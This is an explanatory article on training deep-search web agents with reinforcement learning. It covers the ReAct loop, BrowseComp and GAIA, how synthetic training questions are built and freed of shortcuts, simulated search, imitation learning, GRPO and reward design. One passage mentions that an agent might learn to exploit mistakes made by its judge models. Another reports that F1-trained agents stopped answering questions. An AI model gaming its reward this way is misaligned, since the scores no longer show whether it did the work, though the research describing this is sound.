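# Deep-search web agents trained with reinforcement learning: how they browse, check and retry, and how reliable they are

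## What a deep-search agent is and how it works

A deep-search agent is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that finds hard-to-locate answers through many rounds of searching the web and reading pages. An ordinary chatbot answers from memory, or runs one search and summarises the top results. That works for a simple question such as the capital of Peru, but it works badly when no single page holds the answer, or when the question describes a thing without naming it, so the right search terms aren't known at the start. The agent has to work out those terms from what it finds in earlier searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent by its repeated decisions about what to search next, which source to inspect, and when to stop.

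### Thought, tool call, observation

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a web page itself. Ordinary software called a harness scans the model's output for requests to use a tool, known as tool calls. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text available to the model when it chooses its next step.

In each step of the loop, the model writes a thought, which is a few sentences about what information it has and what is missing, and then a tool call. The harness runs the call and returns an observation, such as a list of search results or the text of a page. The thought, call and observation all stay in the context for the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call. The full record of one attempt, with every thought, call and observation, is called a trajectory.

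This pattern comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), and most agents in this field still follow it. An agent picks its action $a_t$ by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context at step $t$. *ReAct* added thoughts to the possible actions, though they don't affect the outside world. A search brings new text into the context, while a thought $\hat{a}_t$ appends only the model's own words, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. Thoughts are useful because the next action depends on the context. If the context already contains "this paragraph gives no founding date, try the company's own page", a sensible next query is more likely.

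The measured benefit was modest at first. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, the model got 27.4% right with the full loop and 25.7% with the same loop without thoughts. It did slightly better, at 29.4%, when it wrote thoughts but didn't search. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced 56% of those from the thoughts-only method to invented facts or reasoning, but none of those from the full loop. Bad reasoning accounted for 47% of the full loop's sampled failures, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for another 23%.

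Yu and colleagues use only three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (the line or two of text that a search engine shows under a link). A fetch returns the content of one page. Stop ends the run with an answer and the evidence behind it. Many agents can also run code. Others have tools that do more in a single call. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) built a search tool that takes a query and a statement of what the agent is looking for, then has a second model browse the results and return organised notes. One tool call may therefore return ten links in one system and a digest of several pages in another, so counts of tool calls from different papers are only roughly comparable.

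### One question, step by step

Zeng and colleagues quote a question that shows why the agent needs the loop. The task is to name a video game released in 1992, using clues about the series it belongs to. The first game in the series appeared in a world-famous record book and in a publication by, or for, an Australian photographer. The third game inspired a "legacy sequel". The fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. The clues don't indicate which game in the series came out in 1992, so the agent has to identify the series first and then pick the right game from it.

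Here is how a run might go. The series in it is invented, as are the findings; call it Series A.

The agent first decides which clue to search for. Many games came out in 1992, and record books list many games, but a Chinese dub that arrived only with the fifth game in a series is rarer. So the first query is something like "fifth game in series first with Chinese voice acting". Most of the results are about subtitles, but one snippet mentions Series A, whose fifth game has Mandarin voices. The agent fetches that page and finds a list of the games with their years. The second game is from 1992, so the agent now has a candidate to check against the clues.

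| Clue | What the agent does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 1992 | Rereads the list on the open page | The second game came out in 1992: holds |
| First game in a record book | Searches for the title with the record book's name | An entry on the record book's site: holds |
| First game in an Australian photographer's publication | Searches for the title with "Australian photographer" | Nothing relevant: still open |
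| Third game inspired a legacy sequel | Opens a page about the third game | A much later game continues its story: probably holds |
| Fifth game first with a Chinese dub | Opens the language lists for the fourth and fifth games | The fourth game already had one: fails |

The clue about the dub first suggested Series A, but it also rules the series out. More searching might settle the photographer clue, which is still open, but it can't change the mismatch with the dub. The model should therefore reject Series A and issue a new query, though nothing in the loop forces it to. Three of the five clues look good, and if the model writes "Series A II" as its final answer at this point, the harness still treats that as a valid end to the run.

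Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5, an open model, made about 75 tool calls on average per question of this type. Checking a candidate answer took far fewer, a property they call asymmetric verification. A trace in *ToolAnchor* (2026), a paper on tool use by agents, shows how a long run can go wrong. The agent is looking for a game that has a green-hooded character and was made by a studio that also released a virtual-reality title. At steps 91 and 92, a search for one possible game returns zero results, and the model goes back to an answer it already has, *The Last Stand* by Con Artist Games. It raises the possibility that the studio may have made something called *VR Squash*, writes that this "seems mismatched", and then searches for the two names together anyway. By this stage the agent is mostly looking for a fact to support its candidate rather than testing it against the clues.

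### Deep search and deep research

A deep-search agent gives a short answer that someone can check, while a deep-research agent writes a report. For example, a deep-search agent might answer "Which game was it?", while a deep-research agent might write about how dubbing affected the sale of foreign games in China. Two good reports on that topic could look quite different.

Deep-search agents and report-writing agents can use the same tools, and Yu and colleagues give both the same search, fetch and stop. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how their tasks differ. A designer can make a deep-search question harder by chaining on more steps, whereas the sub-questions of a report have to serve one overall goal. A report also needs a suitable scope, because the research never ends if the scope is too wide and turns into a checklist if it is too narrow.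 A grader can mark deep search by whether the agent found the one right fact, while a report can have many acceptable answers and many routes to them.

That last difference has shaped the research. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) points out that short-answer benchmarks have targets a program can verify, which makes them usable for training as well as testing. Reports have no reference answer to compare with. Much of the clearest evidence about trained agents therefore concerns deep search, even where the agents' names suggest otherwise. In *Marco DeepResearch*, for example, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) evaluated Alibaba's agent of that name on six deep-search benchmarks. They regard deep search as the core of deep research, which is reasonable, since a report is not worth much if the agent failed to find the facts it needed.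 But success at finding a single fact is weak evidence that an agent can weigh the many facts in a report.

### One agent or a small team

In the simplest design, a single model writes every thought, makes every tool call, judges its own candidate answers and gives the final answer, all in one growing context. Most research on training uses this design. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a whole team of agents together is still impractical, so researchers train one planning model connected directly to search, browsing and code tools. Builders of finished products increasingly put that planner at the top of a hierarchy, above a coordinator that assigns jobs and a pool of executors that carry them out. The planner then never has to read the raw pages, so its context stays short enough for it to keep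 track of the overall plan.

Zhu and colleagues use a much simpler team with three roles. The main agent splits the question into sub-tasks and assembles the answer. A searcher works on each sub-task. A verifier, with its own web tools, checks both the searcher's results and the final answer, and if a check fails, the team redoes that step. In the video-game run, the main agent might ask the searcher for a series whose fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. If the searcher returns Series A, the verifier opens the language lists and rejects it before the main agent uses it.

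The separate roles do not require separate models. The verifier of Zeng and colleagues has the same framework and search tools as their search agent and differs only in its instructions, which tell it to check a proposed answer and attach a confidence score. Zhu and colleagues use their team of agents to produce training examples, rewrite the team's records as if a single agent had done all the work, and train one fairly small model (8 billion parameters) on the result. That model learns to do the checking that a separate agent did in the team.

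### What training adds

A general-purpose model can run the loop if its instructions explain the tools and perhaps include a few worked examples. Two main kinds of training make it better at this.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example trajectories written by people or by a stronger model. At each point, training makes the model more likely to write what the agent wrote in the example. Zhu and colleagues leave the tools' output in the examples for the model to read but exclude it from the training objective, because the agent doesn't need to learn to write web pages. Li and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning good for teaching the format of a tool call and the basic habits of working step by step. But they say the model copies one particular way of breaking up a problem, and gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes because it always practises from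 the example's earlier steps. If every example goes straight to the right series, the model gets no examples of ruling out Series A.

In reinforcement learning, the model runs the loop itself with real tool calls. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write an example trajectory. Li and colleagues note that a question, its correct answer and a reliable way to check the agent's answer against it are enough. The agent can discover tactics that no example contained, including ways to recover after a useless search. The usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A common training method is GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same question. An outcome reward is crude because it doesn't distinguish the tool calls that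 mattered from the rest, even when there were 75, and it gives a lucky guess full marks.

Most projects use both, with a small dose of imitation so that the model can work the tools at all, and then reinforcement learning.

### From WebGPT to open trained agents

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) already used both kinds of training. The language model GPT-3 used a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page and quote a passage. Each step started from a fresh context with a written summary of the current state as the model's only memory, whereas a ReAct agent carries its history from step to step. After browsing, the model wrote a paragraph-length answer from the question and the passages it had quoted.

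The WebGPT team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better. They trained the model to imitate the demonstrations, and trained a second model on the judgements to predict which answers people would like. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the second model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning improved the answers less than this selection did. Judges preferred the reinforcement-trained model to the model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time, while they preferred the best-of-64 version to that same model 68% of the time.

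ReAct followed in 2022 and at first needed no training. Yao and colleagues put six worked examples into a large model's prompt and gave it three commands for using Wikipedia: search for an entry, look up a phrase in it, and finish. They also fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 trajectories in which the large model had reached the right answer, a method that later projects made standard practice. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 62-billion-parameter model that had only the prompt.

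OpenAI made deep-search agents widely known when it added deep research to ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent, powered by a version of OpenAI's o3 model, that works for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and says this taught it to plan a search and to backtrack when the search goes wrong. According to OpenAI's system card, *deep research*, the tasks ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended ones with a marking scheme, and another model did the grading. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the agent sometimes invented facts, could struggle to tell authoritative sources from rumour, and often failed to convey how unsure it was.

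Research groups soon trained agents of their own. Li and colleagues cover the first wave, from February to September 2025, which includes Search-R1, R1-Searcher, DeepResearcher and WebSailor. Search-R1 was trained on existing question sets such as HotpotQA, while WebSailor used a new set built for its training. Open systems such as Tongyi DeepResearch, MiroThinker and AgentCPM-Explore followed. In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that these systems had rapidly narrowed the gap to commercial products and in some settings closed it. The number of commercial products had also grown. *SearchArt* (2026), which presents another trained search agent, lists research products from Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and the Chinese company Moonshot alongside OpenAI's.

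### What BrowseComp and GAIA ask

Two benchmarks appear in nearly all of this work. One is BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2025. It has about 1,200 questions, including the video-game question. The answers are short, but Zeng and colleagues describe the questions as complex searches through a large space of possible answers, where the relevant information is hard to find.

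*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is older and broader. It contains 466 human-written questions that are simple to understand but tedious to answer, sorted into three levels by the number of steps and tools the question writers needed. In an easy question, the agent must find the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on a US government website. In a medium one, it is given a picture of a pint of ice cream and must work out how far the butterfat content is above or below the federal standard. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the smaller figure, find that person's astronaut group, work out which member of the group spent the least time in space (excluding anyone who never flew), and give the surname and the number of minutes, separated by a semicolon. Human annotators took about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and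 17 on the most complex.

Each GAIA question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. A program checks whether the submitted answer matches it exactly, apart from differences in format. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions and withheld the answers to the other 300 for a public leaderboard.

The two benchmarks are hard in different ways. The astronaut question more or less spells out the steps, and the agent has to complete every one correctly. In the video-game question, each check is easy, but it is hard to know where to begin. GAIA also tests skills that have little to do with searching, such as reading a spreadsheet or listening to an audio clip. Deep-search studies often leave out some of these questions. Zeng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both ran only the text-only ones, so a GAIA score in a deep-search paper usually reflects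 a narrower test than the one Mialon and colleagues designed.

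## Making training questions and a place to search

Reinforcement learning needs many questions with known answers, and the older question sets have become too easy. The 9-billion-parameter agent trained in *DeepSearch-World* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) answers 93.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 31.2% of BrowseComp questions. BrowseComp is hard enough, but developers need its questions for testing, so most projects have language models write new questions for training.

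A training question should be hard but not impossible. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing if all of them are right or all are wrong. The question also needs exactly one right answer. If two video games fit the clues but the answer key lists only one, an agent that finds the other after a careful search gets an outcome reward of zero, and training makes that careful search less likely. The question should not allow shortcuts either. If the first query returns the answer, the agent gets full reward without having followed a lead or ruled out a candidate.

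### Working backwards from an answer

Zhu and colleagues start from the answer, because it is hard to write a question first and then check that it has exactly one answer. One of their two methods uses a knowledge graph, a network of people, places, works and other things linked by facts. They pick an answer with a moderate number of links and enough documents about it. A language model reads those documents and lists the answer's attributes: place, time, quantity, type and relations to other things. The software then searches backwards from the answer for things that lead to it, and a model chooses four to eight of them as intermediate steps.

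A question that named all of these would be easy to search, so the names must be replaced. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses five kinds of replacement. For example, the year 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century", Harvard becomes an Ivy League university, someone called Hannah becomes a person whose first name is a palindrome, the age 42 becomes a multiple of six, and Canada becomes a North American country that doesn't border Mexico.

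Each replacement makes the question vaguer, which makes it harder to search for but also more likely to have other valid answers. Many people, for example, die at an age that is a multiple of six. Zhu and colleagues say that this kind of rewriting often leaves existing training questions with several valid answers or a wrong one.

### Checking that only one answer fits

Their check uses language models in three roles. A generator picks two or three vague constraints from the answer's attributes. An attacker then searches for a rival, meaning something else that satisfies every constraint. If it finds one, an analyzer adds a constraint that helps distinguish the answer from its rivals, and the attacker tries again. The loop ends when the attacker finds no rival and the number of constraints is above a set minimum, or after ten rounds.

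Suppose the answer is a railway station, Station K, which is invented here along with its rivals.

| Round | Constraints | What the attacker finds | What the analyzer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened between 1850 and 1900; stands in a Baltic port | Stations L and M | Its architect also designed the town's library |
| 2 | The three so far | Station M | It closed to passengers for over ten years, then reopened |
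| 3 | All four | Nothing | Nothing: the loop ends |

A model turns the four constraints into a question in ordinary prose. Zhu and colleagues then check the wording for names that give the answer away and drop any question a strong model can answer without searching.

The method relies on each round adding at least one constraint and each constraint removing at least some rivals. The set of rivals can therefore only shrink, but it may not reach zero within ten rounds. The attacker can also only report rivals that it finds. If it misses a Station N because that station's history appears only in a local newspaper archive, the loop still ends, and the question has two right answers.

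Zhu and colleagues compared training on graph-based questions made with the check and on an equal number made without it. With the check, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 26.8% on BrowseComp-ZH (a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp), from 55.3% to 57.6% on GAIA, and from 67.0% to 68.3% on another search benchmark, xBench-DeepSearch. On a random sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp, where the agent did worst, accuracy fell from 14.2% to 13.8%, a difference of less than one question. The gain on GAIA is probably fewer than four of the 166 questions with published answers. (The paper prints this gain as 1.7 points, but its own rows give 2.3.) The check may well help a little, but these differences are small and the experiment is weak evidence for it.

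The experiment also leaves out their second method, in which an agent explores the web and writes a question from what it finds. A separate agent tries to solve the question, and a verifier looks for other answers that fit. If the question fails, the verifier explains why, and the first agent revises it. Producing a second set of questions for comparison would have required too much browsing.

Zhu and colleagues also reviewed 100 finished questions by hand. In fewer than 10%, the answer clearly didn't match the question, and they describe the rest as valid but challenging. Confirming that an answer fits is much easier than ruling out every other answer, so the review is better evidence that the answers are correct than that they are unique. Deng and colleagues tested uniqueness directly by having three annotators check 50 questions from each group in their own dataset. Among questions that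 had needed no revision, 6% had a plausible second answer, compared with 8 to 10% of revised questions. Even careful methods therefore leave some questions where a good answer gets no reward.

Such defects also make difficulty harder to measure. The same strong agent answered 29.0% of Zhu and colleagues' questions and 51.7% of those from open datasets. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that their questions are harder. They probably are, but wrong answer keys would also lower the rate.

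### Shortcuts

The analyzer could have eliminated Stations L and M by adding a single clue, that Station K has the only thirteen-hour clock in Europe. The answer would then be unique, but an agent could find it by searching for the clock and ignoring every other clue.

Deng and colleagues make this precise. Let $C$ be the set of clues in a question and $y^\star$ its answer. Some smaller set of clues $P$ may already fit nothing except $y^\star$, in which case they call it identifying. Let $Q(P)$ be the smallest number of searches that can gather evidence for the clues in $P$, where each search uses only names and values from the question or from earlier results. The question is then only as hard as its cheapest identifying set:

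$$Q^\star = \min_{P \text{ identifying}} Q(P), \qquad Q(P) \ge \max\{M(P), \mathrm{dep}(P)\}.$$

$M(P)$ is the number of searches the agent would need to collect the evidence if it already knew what to type. $\mathrm{dep}(P)$ is the length of the longest chain in which each search needs something that the previous one found. If the evidence takes six searches and the longest chain is four, the agent needs at least six searches. But if one search, using words already in the question, can confirm an identifying set, then $Q^\star = 1$, however many clues the question has. The formula assumes an agent that never guesses and knows nothing about the subject beforehand. A real model that recognises the answer can use fewer searches.

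Deng and colleagues found four kinds of shortcut in actual runs and designed against each.

| Shortcut | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| One result covers several clues | A question asks for a Pacific holding company that began with a hotelier in Apia, Samoa. The first search returns a snippet that names Grey Investment Group and describes its tourism business. | Collect facts from different sources, and combine facts that no single page is likely to state together |
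| One clue is enough | Four events identify a year. A search for just one of them, a US network's first regular colour broadcasts, brings up 1951. | Prefer facts that are true of many things |
| The question contains a searchable phrase | A Canadian union leader said people "want to work, not protest". A search with that phrase finds Jack Munro. | Leave out names and make exact values vague |
| The model already knows | A question about a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and a dead queen. The model proposes Cleopatra before it searches. | Start from obscure subjects, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page |

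For Marie Curie, for instance, the method would use "worked at a university in France" rather than her Nobel Prizes in two sciences. A combined fact might be that two artists performed at the same venue, when each concert is recorded on a different page.

A strong search agent then attempts every draft. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 searches, a model looks for the shortcut and revises the question. One draft asked for the director of a film and gave as clues the digit sum of its running time and an aircraft "shot down by the Soviet Union" in the year of its release. The revision made both clues vaguer, changing a digit sum of 10 to a multiple of 5 and the Soviet Union to an unnamed country during the Cold War. If the agent can't solve a draft, the revision makes some clues narrower, for example by changing "a certain European capital" to the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe.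 Revision fixed 70% of the drafts with shortcuts and made 40% of the unsolved ones solvable. The finished questions are unlike what people usually ask, so they give an agent more practice at solving puzzles than at answering ordinary questions.

A question can take many searches even when it has a shortcut to the answer, so keeping the questions that take the most searches is a simple but unreliable way to choose them. On questions from OpenSeeker, an open dataset, a strong agent made 50 searches on average in its successful runs, though the right answer had already appeared after 2.5 rounds.

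Deng and colleagues tested whether this matters for training by building four sets of 3,000 trajectories, all generated by the same stronger model. Three sets used questions from existing datasets and averaged 30, 65 and 100 searches per question. Models trained on them scored 55.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% on BrowseComp. The fourth set used the new questions, also averaging 100 searches, and the model trained on it scored 63.9%. Going from 65 to 100 searches therefore added only one point, while switching to the new questions added about three. The sets may also differ in topic and style, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. A second experiment also suggests that shortcuts matter. When Deng and colleagues removed their countermeasures in stages, a smaller model's score fell from 61.9% to 58.1% and then to 54.9%.

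Deng and colleagues' main agent, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 62.9% for the model they started from. It came close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model whose trajectories it imitated, which scored 84.4%. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so some of the gain must come from having a very good teacher, and the result doesn't show how well these questions would work for reinforcement learning.

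Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SearchMaster*, do use reinforcement learning, with one model that both writes the questions and solves them. They found that it often browsed several documents and then wrote a question that one of them could answer alone. They now make it build an explicit chain of evidence across documents first. The question writer also earns a reward for difficulty, based on the shallowest successful attempt:

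$$r = 0.2 + 0.8\,\min(h_{\min}/10,\ 1),$$

where $h_{\min}$ is the smallest number of different queries in any attempt that got the right answer. Suppose three attempts succeed, with 3, 9 and 15 queries. The average is 9, which would give a reward of 0.92, but the shortest gives only 0.44. One quick success is enough to show that a shortcut exists. It could also be a lucky guess, and the formula treats the two alike.

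### Live and simulated search

An agent also needs somewhere to search during training. Most open projects pay for a commercial service that searches the live web. According to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a December 2026 announcement by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a single training run can generate roughly 10 million queries. The services charge for these queries. They also limit how many they accept per second, so beyond some point, any computers a developer adds will only wait for results.

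The live web also changes from one moment to the next. An agent can send the same query in two attempts at a question and get different results, and training then rewards or penalises it for a difference it didn't cause. Geng and colleagues avoid this with a fixed environment in which search and page reading are reproducible. It comes with 420,000 questions, each made from a random walk that starts at one entity and follows links to others for several steps. Their agent learns from its own filtered attempts rather than by imitating a stronger model.

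In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues build the questions and the search environment together. An agent explores a collection of documents from as few as 100 starting points, such as names or user queries, and writes questions, each with a way to grade the answer. Software then simulates the queries an agent would probably make for those questions and fetches the matching web pages once. During training, the agent searches only the stored collection. The team compared this with training on the live web, and tested agents trained each way on the live web.

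| | Trained on the live web | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average wait for search per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web | 35.4% | 38.2% |

Accuracy was 27.5% before training. The fees cover only search, not the computers that run the model. Ai2 also shows the advantage of simulated training growing as a developer adds processors, but that chart assumes a live-web limit of 300 requests per second. A developer with a higher limit would see a smaller advantage.

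DR-Tulu2-4B, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained from Qwen3.5-4B using only reinforcement learning, scored 44.6% on BrowseComp. Qwen3.5-4B scored 53.2% without extra training in Deng and colleagues' tests, but their harness let the model clear its context and start again up to five times, and the two teams' setups may differ in other ways. BrowseComp scores are therefore useful for comparing training questions or environments mainly when they come from the same setup.

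Ai2 reports "no observed sim-to-real gap", meaning that an agent loses nothing when it moves from simulated search to the live web. The table supports this for Ai2's environment, where the agent trained in simulation came out 2.8 points ahead. The claim shouldn't be extended to simulated search in general, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found a gap and that agents trained on ready-made collections often do worse than agents trained with live search. In their own tests with the same questions, a fixed collection such as Wikipedia gave worse results than one with the added web pages. Their environment works at least partly because it holds a copy of the pages an agent would probably have looked for. It doesn't have to imitate a good search engine, since agents trained with a weaker one learned to search more persistently and did better on the live web.

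Tan and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They trained only on a local collection of about 15 million documents. Their 9-billion-parameter model gained 30.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of its own. Its average gain over six benchmarks was 13.3 points, which works out to about 10 points on the other five, all of which use online search. Some of what the model learned may work only with a fixed collection, or the other benchmarks may be harder to improve on. Telling these explanations apart requires a second model trained on the live web, which Chen and colleagues' comparison provides.

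A stored collection also gives an agent no practice with search outages or with pages that have changed since they were saved. An average benchmark score could easily hide a weakness in handling these problems, so anyone who wants an agent to follow breaking news should test for it separately.

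## Training the agent with rewards

Training usually starts with imitation and then moves on to reinforcement learning.

### Imitation

To a language model, a trajectory is one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In supervised fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k\,(-\log p_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to token $k$ of the example's $n$ tokens, given all the tokens before it. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for the instructions and tool outputs, so only the agent's own tokens count.

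Without the mask, training could teach the model to write the tool's reply itself instead of waiting for it. If a page in the example gives 1992 as a game's release year, unmasked training pushes the model to produce "1992" before the tool has replied. *WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mask and reports that it improves performance and robustness.

The examples need filtering. The simplest filter keeps every attempt that reached the right answer, including lucky guesses. In *InfoFlow*, Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025) had their starting model attempt 18,000 questions twice each and kept the correct attempts. A stronger model then removed those that had succeeded by chance or through faulty reasoning, leaving about 3,450.

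Successful attempts may also contain few moments where the agent doubts an answer and changes it. Zhu and colleagues add such moments by converting their agent team's records into single-agent examples. If the verifier rejected Series A, the converted example shows one agent finding Series A, deciding to check the fourth game's languages, seeing the mismatch and searching again. Zhu and colleagues also reuse failed attempts. A verifier diagnoses what went wrong, the agent tries again with that feedback, and the new attempt becomes an example if it succeeds.

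Adding the converted team trajectories to ordinary single-agent ones raised accuracy from 57.6% to 62.8% on GAIA and from 68.3% to 70.3% on xBench-DeepSearch. The gains were only 0.2 points on BrowseComp-ZH and 0.7 on the 200-question BrowseComp sample. The combined set was also larger, so some of the improvement may be due to having more examples rather than to the checks in the team trajectories.

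How much imitation training a model needs depends on what it can already do. When He and colleagues skipped imitation training, their 14-billion-parameter model produced malformed tool calls and scored zero. Luo and colleagues' agent scored 23.2% on BrowseComp-Plus with it and 10.2% without it. But DR-Tulu2-4B learned by reinforcement alone, probably because its newer starting model could already use tools.

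Imitation can also make a model perform worse. In He and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls from 3.0 to 9.2 per question, while accuracy fell from 52.0% to 46.1%. The model copied the long searches in its examples, but many of its calls were repetitive or irrelevant, and it overlooked evidence in the search results. After imitation training, a 14-billion-parameter model made even more calls, 13.4 per question, but its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 68.8%. Reinforcement learning later cut most of the larger model's runs to between five and eight calls.

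### How GRPO turns scores into training

When Zhu and colleagues train with GRPO, they maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right],$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

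| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The model's adjustable numbers, which training changes |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over training questions and the attempts at them |
| $q$, $G$ | The question, and the number of attempts at it |
| $o_i$, $R_i$ | What the model wrote in attempt $i$, and the reward for that attempt |
| $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ | The model now, and the slightly older version that made the attempts |
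| $\rho_i$ | How many times as likely the model is to write attempt $i$ now as it was then |
| $\hat{A}_i$ | The advantage: how far attempt $i$ scored above or below the group's average, in standard deviations |
| $\epsilon$ | The limit on how much one batch of attempts can change the model |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\beta$ | A measure of how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, that reference model, and the weight of the penalty for moving |

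Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Training then makes everything the agent wrote in the two right attempts more likely and everything in the other six less likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a right attempt more likely stops increasing the objective once the model is 1.2 times as likely to write it as before.

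If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but the software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the agent learns nothing from the attempts, even though it may have made hundreds of tool calls.

| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
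|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The table also shows that a rare success gets a large advantage, 2.65 if it is the only one. This helps if the agent has found a good way to search, but a lucky guess gets the same advantage.

Wasted groups are common. Luo and colleagues had a small agent attempt each question in a test set four times. It failed all four attempts on 76.7% of the questions before imitation training and on 46.0% afterwards. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem by selecting questions by success rate. They ran 256 attempts at each question and kept those with a success rate between 2.5% and 10%, or up to 50% for questions from an easier source. Even at a 10% success rate, a group of eight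 attempts contains at least one success only 57% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues set aside just over 2,000 questions for reinforcement learning. An inexpensive model judged each answer and passed doubtful cases to a stronger one.

| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 59.2% | 61.2% | +2.0 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 68.3% | 75.0% | +6.7 |
| BrowseComp, 200 questions | 16.5% | 17.3% | +0.8 |
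| BrowseComp-ZH | 27.1% | 29.3% | +2.2 |

The average gain is 2.9 points. (The paper's text gives 2.6 points over five benchmarks, but its table lists only these four.) On the BrowseComp sample, the gain amounts to fewer than two questions, which could easily be chance. Restarts and checks at run time later added 15.0 points on the same sample without more training.

### Scoring the final answer

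The reward depends on a program or model that decides whether an answer is right. Exact match is the strictest method. If the answer key has "12 March 1992", "March 12th, 1992" scores zero. Many projects instead use the F1 score, which measures shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that the agent gave). But "12 March 1993" shares two of its three words with the key, so it scores 0.67 even though it is wrong.

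*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards in the Search-R1 setting, where an agent answers fairly short questions from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with exact match gave an average accuracy of 42.2% over seven question sets, against 39.1% with F1. The F1 runs tended to collapse partway through training. The agent stopped answering many questions, though the answers it did give remained about as accurate as before.

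No answer and a wrong answer both score zero, so the reward does not discourage the agent from not answering. Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. These penalties stopped the collapse and raised accuracy to 42.9%, slightly above the accuracy with the exact-match reward.

Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a language model that judges whether the answer matches the reference answer in meaning, and their agent did much better. The small model they used as the judge in training agreed with the stronger one they used for testing in 97.6% of cases, and an even cheaper model worked about as well. The agent might learn to exploit mistakes that both judges make, though this risk seems minor with short answers. Wan and colleagues also checked 100 of the test judgements by hand and found strong agreement. Adding a small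 bonus for finishing in the correct format made almost no difference.

### What a single score leaves out

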